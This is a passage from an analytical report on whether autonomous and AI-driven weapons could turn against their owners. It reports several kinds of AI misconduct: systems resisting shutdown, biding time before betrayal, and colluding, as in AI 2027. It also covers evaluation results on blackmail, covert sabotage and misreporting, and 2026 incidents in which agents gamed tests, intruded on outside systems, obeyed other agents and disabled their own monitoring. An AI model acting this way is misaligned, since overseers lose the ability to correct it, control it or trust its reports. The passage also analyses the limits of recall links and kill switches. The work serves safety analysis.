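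Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that such errors will occur but doubts they will become dramatic. He thinks the range of errors narrows as systems become more capable and are trained on data covering more of the world. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from the American company OpenAI, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

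That is encouraging, but what a model writes in a chat may not predict what it does when it can act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave safely almost entirely through chats. This had been enough for earlier models that people mostly chatted with, but not once models used software tools by themselves.

### Why many aims favour staying switched on

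A system that has to destroy ten missile sites cannot do so after its owners switch it off. If it understands this, that aim gives it a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. Researchers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps achieve a wide range of final goals. Steve Omohundro described several such goals in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a similar list. Another is protecting one's final goals from change, so a weapon might also resist a software update.

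In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that, roughly, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, suppose a system can end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its preferences among them are random. Shutdown will be its favourite only a quarter of the time, and with 100 possible states, only 1% of the time. But nobody trains a weapon by choosing its preferences at random, and designers can reward a system for accepting shutdown. The result is therefore little guide to how often real training would produce a system that resists shutdown.

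Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim.

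Thorstad is probably right about that, but a weapon can turn on its own side without seeking power over humanity. The drone in Hamilton's story only had to stop one order from reaching it. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of human extinction than against the possibility that a weapon could resist its commander.

Some weapons have little reason to resist being switched off. A loitering munition destroys itself when it succeeds, so its aim gives it no reason to outlast the mission. Resistance can also make shutdown more likely. If the owners have a 1% chance of recalling a system during its task, but resisting would give them a 5% chance of noticing and ending the task, the system is more likely to finish if it doesn't resist. The reasons to resist are strongest for systems with long tasks and a lot left to do, such as a campaign planner or a cyber agent that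 spends years in an enemy's network.

### When a capable system would turn

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI would be unwise to rebel early, because it would have to escape human control and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict because escape is easier for a small, agile program that attends to the outside world, while self-improvement takes time and a larger program. The AI would also have to fight both its creators and their rivals, and nobody would help if its changes to its own code made it crash. If it cooperated instead, it would have its owners' help until they had won, and could turn on them afterwards.

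Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success if it rebels now and a 60% chance if it rebels in five years, after its owners have won the war. Each year, its owners have a 10% chance of discovering its aims or replacing it. The system then has a 59% chance of lasting five years (0.9^5), so waiting gives it about a 35% chance of success overall, seven times its chance if it rebels now.

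Victory would also remove one reason for loyalty. A system that has just helped to defeat a strong foreign enemy would no longer have to face that enemy after a coup, whereas the generals in the guardianship dilemma still would.

Good service in war is weak evidence of loyalty, because a hostile system may also serve well while it waits for a chance to turn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has hostile aims. If every hostile system would wait, the chance is still 10% after years of excellent service. If half of them would have given themselves away by then, it falls to about 5%. Competition makes the problem worse. Turchin and Denkenberger expect projects whose AI cooperates to overtake projects whose AI rebels. If they are right, the systems that armies come to rely on will all have good records, whether they are loyal or waiting.

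If the army replaces its model every month or so, as the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting commercial models might lead it to do, a hostile system would have almost no chance of lasting until victory. Unless it could pass its aims on to its successor, it would have to act early, when it is weaker and easier to catch, or give up.

The argument assumes a system that plans over years, keeps the same aim throughout and hides it without making a mistake. There is no public evidence that any system does this.

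### The secret deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best-known story in which AIs on both sides of a rivalry bide their time before betraying their own side. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

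Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. In 2028 its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs have different aims but agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries arm rapidly.

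In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The governments think it will serve both nations, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' aims. Consensus-1 waits until people trust it, then kills almost everyone in 2030. This is an extreme form of joint loss, in which neither human side wins because both sides' weapons have turned against them.

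Two such systems might not be able to trust each other. Turchin and Denkenberger considered whether AIs could prove their intentions by showing each other their source code, but thought the code could be faked. Without proof, each AI would have to arm against the other. In *AI 2027*, the AIs address this problem by gradually introducing the jointly designed system on both sides. If one side cheats when 30% of its infrastructure has been replaced, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure. This would deter cheating only if each side could check that the other was installing the agreed system.

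The scenario needs several things to be true:

- AI systems surpass people at AI research, and then at politics and strategy, within about a year.
- Training gives them unintended aims, which hundreds of thousands of copies pursue together.
- Their makers never find conclusive proof of this, and decide to carry on despite the warning signs.
- The systems can build successors that share their aims, although human researchers have no reliable way to do this.
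- Both governments let AI run much of their defence and industry.
- Systems with different aims can bargain in secret and hold each other to the result.
- Robot factories multiply until the systems no longer need people.

If each of these seven had an independent 70% chance of being true, all seven would be true only about 8% of the time. They are not independent, because a system clever enough to deceive its makers would probably also be good at politics, so the combined probability would be higher. Other routes might also end similarly. *AI 2027* acknowledges that "much of this is guesswork" and compares predicting such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

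The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. With more companies near the front, more systems could join a secret deal, but more could also expose one.

### Whether training for war makes misalignment likelier

A good weapon has to deceive the enemy, survive attacks and destroy things. Turchin and Denkenberger suspect that training an AI system to do this would also change its aims. They argue that a system tends to solve problems with the tools it already has, so one that is better at violence than at negotiation will probably choose violence. It might also keep preparing for war indefinitely, as they think the Soviet Union did at the expense of the workers it claimed to serve. This argument rests on analogy, not experiments.

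Some experimental evidence comes from language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the user wanted flawed code for a security class.

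The reason for a harmful act may therefore affect a model's aims more than the act itself does. If the same is true of weapons, training one to deceive a declared enemy on lawful orders might be fairly safe, while accidentally rewarding it for misleading its own commanders could be dangerous. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a weapon.

Training a model on different text about AI can also improve its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave it a different name. They think the new name made the model rely less on its safety training and more on how AIs behave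 in the text it had learned from, much of it science fiction. A contractor who gave a model a new name and a role in a war might similarly weaken the effect of its safety training.

Survival training that teaches a drone to keep flying through jamming and false commands also teaches it to ignore signals that would stop it. A genuine recall order would also stop it, so unless the drone can reliably tell genuine orders from jamming and false commands, it may learn that the safest response is to ignore them all.

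### Tests of current models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in invented situations. In the best-known one, the model managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models did not blackmail him in a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict with their assigned goal. In an even more contrived situation, most of them cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

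*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argues that studies like this show less than people assume. It compares them with experiments in the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace discredited those results when he reviewed hours of video and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. The paper criticises the AI studies for using too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and language that credits models with intentions. The blackmail test closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The paper argues that this shows a model can produce harmful behaviour, but reveals little about how often it would do so in real use.

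They also ask whether a model with conflicting instructions is scheming or merely confused. A model might waver between completing its task and shutting down just as it might waver between recommending one dessert and another that it has been told is better, though only the shutdown case sounds sinister.

Kutasov and colleagues partly support this criticism. They concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, not from Anthropic accidentally rewarding it. The model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and to act as it expected an AI in such a story to act. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave in ordinary office work. The explanation is less reassuring for weapons, because a war could easily resemble a dramatic story, and a missile would do the same damage if the model fired it while playing a role.

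Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test on models from several developers and found no harmful actions. Some of the blackmail responses were cut off before they finished, but those models were refusing too. But both scenarios were already public, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less familiar ones.

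Training an AI directly on a test can hide a fault without fixing it, and an army that trained a weapon to pass its acceptance trials would run that risk. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in three tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of why the AI resisted brought the rate down to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced the rate just as much, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader assessment.

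New test scenarios still expose problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from six developers. In one simulation, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that its team leader had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it reported a successful run and admitted the sabotage only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most models sometimes interfered without permission but told the team.

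Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for situations that would produce failures, so these rates are not a basis for ranking the models or predicting their behaviour in real use. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

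Another of their experiments is relevant to using one AI to check another. They asked models to judge whether a different model had followed its instructions. That model had refused to help with surveillance or with distressing experiments on AI. When Claude Opus 4.8 read that a truthful answer would train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 74% of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, it gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Many people would sympathise with its reasons, but a commander who relies on an AI inspector needs accurate reports, including about conduct the inspector approves of.

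### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused damage without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The test took place in an isolated environment, and the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. AI agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

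The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Many agents already had the right answer but expected the grader to check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so their effort did not raise their scores. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during training, which had reinforced them. This may have contributed to the agents' behaviour.

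This aim is much more modest than survival or conquest, but the agents pursued it in some of the ways the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This supports the claim that capable systems will seek useful resources. It does not show that they will seek control of humanity, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a plan that extended beyond the test.

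The incident also gives reason to be less optimistic than Thorstad about models that understand morality. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had been authorised. In a military network, that would mean taking orders from outside the chain of command. But some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

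The message board is mixed evidence on whether AIs could make a secret deal like the one in *AI 2027*. Agents with separate tasks found each other, divided up the work and adopted each other's goals, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They came from one company and had compatible tasks, so they did not have to trust a rival with different aims.

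It later emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, a wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*, the company called it "an instance of misalignment" and said its disclosure practices needed to expand.

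Anthropic disclosed its own cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

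These agents were not very good at hiding what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running tally by a research group that evaluates AI systems, counts 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. That finding may already be out of date, because in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

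### From general agents to weapons

None of these systems was a weapon. Most weapons that select their own targets today run narrow software that cannot form or conceal a plan, so this evidence barely applies to them. It applies more directly to the software that armed forces use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, which increasingly runs on the same general models.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that such models now run on classified American military networks. Staff can also build AI agents on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which has reached over 1.3 million users, and let them work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the government should treat these models as it treats employees with security clearances, who can leak or sabotage from the inside. They call the risks from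 models and employees "functionally indistinguishable", which seems too strong, since a model, unlike an employee, can run as thousands of copies and have its decisions replayed in a test. But their central point is sound, because a model with access to targeting data could harm its own side without controlling any missiles.

How likely this is depends heavily on the safeguards around the model. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the July incident, using the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Military versions may have tighter or looser controls than these. The court record in Anthropic's case showed that a supplier may have no access to its model once it runs on classified systems, so the company that knows the model best may never find out how it behaves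 there.

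## Why a weapon that has turned is hard to stop

An army whose weapon has turned on it can order the weapon to stop, jam its signals, shoot it down, or wait for its battery or fuel to run out. If the weapon is software, the army can switch off the computers that run it. An enemy would try most of the same things, so engineers design weapons to resist them, and those protections tend to work against the owner too.

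An army has advantages in stopping its own weapon that an enemy lacks. It knows the design, holds the codes, and usually keeps the weapon in its own depot until launch. How much these advantages help depends on what the army wanted the weapon to withstand.

### Drones that fly through jamming

Soldiers who see one of their own radio-controlled drones coming at them can call its pilot or use a jammer. Ordinary drones of this kind are easy to jam, so both armies in Ukraine have looked for alternatives.

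A fibre-optic drone resists jamming because it has no radio link. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates the first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia sent such drones against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. A cable thinner than fishing line connects each drone to its operator over more than 30 km, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 km. A jammer cannot protect friendly soldiers from such a drone, but the pilot keeps control until impact and can still turn it away. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) points out that the cable can be cut, so the soldiers could also try that if they found it in time.

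A self-guided drone can also operate without a pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, because the drone no longer needs constant piloting and a steady link. When Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones in June 2025, AI took over the drones that had lost contact with their pilots, according to Ukrainian security agents cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

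Once a drone like this loses contact, its owner cannot recall it and a friendly jammer will not divert it. Designers could make it fly home whenever the link fails, but Klare, in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, doubts that a swarm would follow such a rule in battle. Even if it did, the enemy could send every drone home by jamming the link, so an army that wants the higher success rate has to let the drones carry on without contact.

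*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones used AI to identify targets and killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. A friendly patrol that entered such an area after the launch would have only the software to protect it. However, the CNAS analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely.

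### Speed, numbers, dispersal and concealment

Speed leaves a supervisor too little time to intervene. The Gettysburg's watch captain took almost five minutes to give an order, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 8 km in that time. Scharre imagines a war several decades from now in which swarms fight so fast that a commander, like a coach on the sidelines, can change the general plan but cannot step in during play. Stock exchanges can stop runaway trading algorithms by halting trading for everyone, but Scharre sees no good equivalent in war. A commander could halt only their own swarm, and the enemy's would keep attacking.

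A large number of turned weapons would overwhelm the defences that might shoot down a single one. Defences that stop 95% of attackers will usually stop one drone but let through about 50 out of 1,000. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year. If a bad update turned 1% of a fleet that size, the owner would face 15,000 hostile drones.

Dispersal makes it harder to stop weapons before they take off. An army that keeps all its drones in one depot can lock them in, but it also gives the enemy an easy target, so it has good reason to spread them among many small launch sites. A state's own drones are also already inside its defences, as Ukraine's drones were inside Russia's in the June 2025 attack. Ukraine had smuggled them in beforehand, and they destroyed at least 13 aircraft, worth $7 billion by Ukraine's estimate.

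A turned weapon may be hard to detect or to recognise as hostile. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains that many counter-drone systems search for radio signals, so a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can often avoid them. A turned weapon may also still carry its own side's identification. If it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query with the correct code, a careful crew will hold its fire, so the procedures that prevent fratricide could help the weapon get close.

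### Cyber agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to armed robots and too little to cyber agents, software that attacks computer networks without supervision. A cyber agent that runs in one data centre is as easy to stop as a single drone, because its owner can cut the connection or seize the machine. Once the agent has copied itself to computers in many countries, neither step is enough. It could also split itself into parts that run on different machines and store spare copies of those parts elsewhere, so that surviving machines could rebuild whatever defenders delete.

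If defenders have a 99% chance of removing each copy of a turned weapon, independently of the others, their chance of removing every copy is 90% for ten copies (0.99^10), 37% for 100, and almost zero for 1,000. An army that destroyed 99% of 1,000 turned drones would have ten left, but ten surviving copies of a cyber agent could copy themselves until there were 1,000 again.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no fully autonomous agent of this kind in service. They thought AI was weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. AI has probably improved at this since then, given how far OpenAI's agents got when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Governments also want such agents. According to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, the American government promises in its cyber strategy of March 2026 to adopt AI agents for both defence and "disruption".

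Dubber and Lazar accept that few computers could host a copy of a capable model, because such models are large and need powerful chips, and that a model split between continents would run slowly. But they expect a well-funded state to overcome these limits within a few years. Moving such large files might also give the agent away, but they reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a thief copies the data and leaves, while a running model keeps using electricity and computing time that the machine's owner is paying for.

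The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were a few hundred kilobytes each and could not adapt, yet they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Scharre notes that the people who wrote the Conficker worm released new variants as defenders fought the old ones, and he worries that future malware could make such changes by itself.

If a cyber agent relies on a model in its owner's data centre, the owner can stop the agent by switching off the model. The owner has to do this before the model is copied elsewhere, because the agent could then run on the copy.

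### What a recall link costs

A recall link lets the owner stop a turned weapon, but it also gives the enemy a way to interfere with a loyal one. The owner should keep the link if

q × r × L > h × K

where q is the chance that the weapon turns, r is the chance that recall then works, and L is the loss that recall would avert. On the other side, h is the chance that the enemy exploits the link and K is the loss if that happens.

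Suppose r is 0.8, L is 100, h is 0.05 and K is 20. The expected loss from the link is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. If the weapon has a 1% chance of turning, the link's expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8, so the owner drops it. If the chance is 2%, the benefit is 1.6 and the owner keeps it. The benefit equals the loss when the chance is 1.25%.

The enemy can move this point. Stealing codes and probing for flaws raises h, and jamming lowers r. With L and K unchanged, the break-even point rises quickly:

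| Enemy effort against the link | Chance of exploiting it (h) | Chance that recall works (r) | Keep the link if the chance of turning exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 5% | 0.8 | 1.25% |
| High | 10% | 0.6 | 3.3% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.4 | 10% |

In the last row, an owner who expects a 5% chance of betrayal or error would still remove the off switch, because the enemy's efforts have made the switch's expected harm greater than its benefit. The weapon itself is no safer than before. Competition can therefore lead governments to remove off switches even if both sides estimate every number correctly.

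An army at war faces jamming every day but may never have seen one of its own weapons turn against it, so it is likely to take the risk of jamming seriously and treat the risk of a weapon turning as zero.

The value of r also depends on why the weapon turned. Recall should work fairly well on a drone that has mistaken a friendly truck for an enemy one, if someone notices in time. A hijacker would probably change the codes, and a system with aims of its own may have reasons to resist shutdown. If r is 0.8 for mistakes, which make up half of all cases, and 0 for the other half, the average r is 0.4 and the break-even point in the original example doubles to 2.5%.

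K also depends on what the link can do. An enemy who breaks into a link that can only disarm a drone can waste that drone, but K is much larger if the link can also assign new targets, because the enemy can then use the drone as a weapon.

### Always and never

Nuclear forces have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available when ordered into use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve.

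A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, expected them to protect against a deranged individual and to deter troops from using the weapons without permission, but he did not think the available locks could fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized.

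A weapon locked by a permissive action link (PAL) stays locked if no code arrives, whereas a missile with a recall link continues its flight if no recall order arrives. The lock is safer, but an enemy who cuts communications before the code arrives can leave the weapon useless. To address this, Wiesner proposed letting headquarters release the code to the unit in the field if circumstances demanded it. He acknowledged that this would return readiness and control to what they were without the locks.

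American nuclear missiles have no recall link. Test missiles carry a device that lets a safety officer destroy them if they fly off course, but Strategic Air Command refused to put it on armed missiles. According to a history quoted in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight. In the formula, h may have been small, but K was the whole missile force.

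Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) argues that engineers could keep an enemy from triggering the missiles' destruct system. The destruct order could be a random 32-bit number, one of about four billion possible values. If the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have roughly a one in 43 million chance of guessing it. Separate centres could hold different codes, so that one spy could not disarm the whole force. After an irrevocable decision to go to war, a second code could permanently switch off the destruct system. Allen and Levin, a retired general and a technology executive, argue that a secure link is even more practical today.

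These solutions only partly suit drones. Good codes lower h, but they don't prevent jamming, which lowers r. A long-range missile coasts through space for 20 minutes or more within reach of satellites, while a drone may spend its whole flight near enemy jammers. Frankel's destruct system is meant mainly for an accidental or unauthorised launch in peacetime or a crisis. His second code could switch the system off during a war, when intelligent weapons do most of their fighting.

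Letting a drone choose targets while out of contact is closer to another nuclear practice, pre-delegation. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must have everything needed to give a valid order, so the system relies on the commander's integrity. Armed forces spend a great deal on checking the integrity of officers who handle nuclear weapons, but they have no comparably reliable way to check a trained model.

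At the extreme, a government can favor "always" so strongly that its weapons fire even if its leaders are dead. War on the Rocks calls these "dead hand" systems. Dubber and Lazar think a cyber version would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. The agent running it would have to treat silence from its government as a possible reason to attack, so trying to stop it by cutting off its communications could make it attack.

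Cost is another reason to favour "always" in cheap weapons. A state will pay for elaborate locks on nuclear weapons because a single unauthorised explosion could start a nuclear war. But some of Ukraine's drones cost about $500. If a secure recall device added $100 to each, the price of six drones would buy only five, and a commander who is already short of drones would notice the loss every day.

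### Armies that cannot switch off their machines

A military may depend too heavily on its weapons to switch them off, even when the off switch works. Commanders attribute up to 70–80% of casualties in Ukraine to drones. *Engines of war* quotes CSIS as saying that Ukraine aims eventually to replace its soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines. This would save many lives but leave fewer people able to hold the front while engineers fix a fault.

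Suppose an army discovers a fault that might turn its entire drone fleet against it, which would do 100 units of damage. Grounding the fleet for a week would do 10 units of damage if infantry and artillery can hold the line without it, and 60 if they cannot. An army that can hold the line should ground its drones if it thinks the chance of turning is above 10%, but an army that cannot should wait until the chance is above 60%. If both put the chance at 30%, the second army keeps flying drones that it has good reason to distrust. These numbers are invented, but whenever a shutdown would do more harm to the second army, that army has reason to accept a higher risk before grounding its drones.

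This dependence tends to build up gradually. Each time an army replaces a unit of soldiers with machines, it saves lives and can still fall back on other units. By the time it has few such units left, it may need months or years to recruit and train more soldiers. Headquarters can become dependent too. Officers who have always relied on software to keep friendly aircraft apart may not be able to do it with maps and radios.

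A second fleet with different software would help, since a fault in one fleet would be less likely to affect the other. But it would cost more, and armies usually prefer standard equipment because it is easier to supply and repair.

Most armed forces are far from this point. Scharre estimated in 2025 that the American military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. The Pentagon's orders of January 2026 aim to close that gap, so bureaucratic delay may not protect against this risk for much longer.

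### How long a turned weapon could last

Physical weapons need people to supply them. Dubber and Lazar argue that a robot that escapes control will run out of fuel or ammunition or break down, which makes a single rogue machine more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Small drones run out especially fast. Robotics Press' *Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Defeat Electronic Warfare as Russia Deploys Jam-Proof Strike Systems* gives one Russian fibre-optic model a flight time of 20–30 minutes, and a drone that destroys itself can attack only once. The rest of the force may also stay under the owner's control. If one drone in ten turns, the owner still controls nine drones for every one that turned, along with its soldiers, ships and aircraft.

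These limits are the best reason to doubt that a drone swarm could defeat the state that built it. They matter less if all the drones share the fault, or if a weapon starts next to an airfield or a headquarters, where it can do serious damage quickly. Automated supply could also weaken these limits. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine increasingly relies on ground robots to carry supplies to the front. But people still make the batteries and shells and do most of the repairs, so a turned force would soon need their help.

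| Turned system | How long it could keep going | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | Less than an hour | An empty battery, or its own explosion |
| Armed drone boat | Days | Lack of fuel, or an attack by loyal forces |
| Targeting or planning software on the owner's computers | Until someone notices, perhaps months | Switching it off, if the army can fight without it |
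| Cyber agent with copies on other people's computers | Possibly years | Finding every copy |

The times for the drone and the boat are based on the endurance of existing models, and the rest are rough estimates. A cyber agent that spreads by itself would be the hardest to stop, but nobody is publicly known to have fielded one.

Targeting and planning software is already in use, and it is not physically limited in the same way as drones. If it began to choose the wrong targets without anyone noticing, loyal soldiers would keep fuelling and arming the weapons that fire at those targets for as long as they trusted the software.

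## How the chance of turning widens the range of war outcomes

People who forecast wars usually assume that each side's weapons will keep fighting for that side. If weapons can turn against their owner, the stronger side may lose because of its own weapons, or neither side may win. Nobody knows how likely a modern force is to turn, so the calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate how much the possibility matters.

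### Win, lose and joint loss

Suppose side A would beat side B 80% of the time if neither side's weapons turned against it. Each side's force has the same chance, q, of turning, independently of the other. If only one force turns, the other side wins, and if both turn, both sides lose.

When q is 0.1, both forces stay loyal in 81% of wars (0.9 × 0.9). A wins four-fifths of those, or 64.8% of all wars. It also wins the 9% in which only B's force turns (0.1 × 0.9), for a total of 73.8%. B wins the other 16.2% in which both forces stay loyal and the 9% in which only A's force turns, for a total of 25.2%. In the remaining 1%, both forces turn and both sides lose. The table also gives the results if both forces always turn together or not at all.

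| Chance that each force turns | A wins | B wins | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10%, independently | 73.8% | 25.2% | 1% |
| 10%, together | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 30%, independently | 60.2% | 30.8% | 9% |
| 30%, together | 56% | 14% | 30% |

When each side's weapons can turn independently, the stronger side's advantage shrinks. The gap between A's and B's chances of winning is 0.6 × (1 − q)², so it falls from 60 percentage points to about 49 when q is 0.1 and 29 when q is 0.3. B's chance of winning rises until q reaches 0.375, because A would otherwise win more wars and so has more wins to lose when its weapons turn. A would fail to win 20% of wars if no weapons could turn, but almost 40% if q were 0.3.

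If the forces turn together, B gains nothing, because A's force never turns alone. Joint losses change the most, rising from 1% to 10% of wars when q is 0.1. Rival forces could turn together if both armies built their systems on the same freely downloadable model or trained them on the same poisoned text, or if the systems colluded, as in *AI 2027*.

The two sides' forces may also have different chances of turning. If A became stronger by fielding intelligent weapons sooner and with less testing, its force might have a 20% chance of turning and B's only 5%. A would then win about 65% of wars and B about 34%.

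All of this assumes that a force turns as a whole and that this decides the war. The second assumption matters. Suppose that A still has a 50% chance of winning if only its own force turns, because its soldiers can contain the damage, and a 95% chance if only B's force turns. If both turn, A's chance stays at 80%. When q is 0.1, A then wins about 79% of wars, compared with 80% if no weapons could turn. The risk therefore changes the forecast substantially only if enough weapons turn at once to overwhelm the rest of the army.

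### When weapons fail together

In a fleet of 10,000 drones that each have a 1% chance of turning, 100 will turn on average. If they turn independently, the number will almost always be between 70 and 130, and a commander can plan for that as for any other steady loss. The standard deviation of the share that turns, a measure of how far it typically differs from the average, is only 0.1 percentage points.

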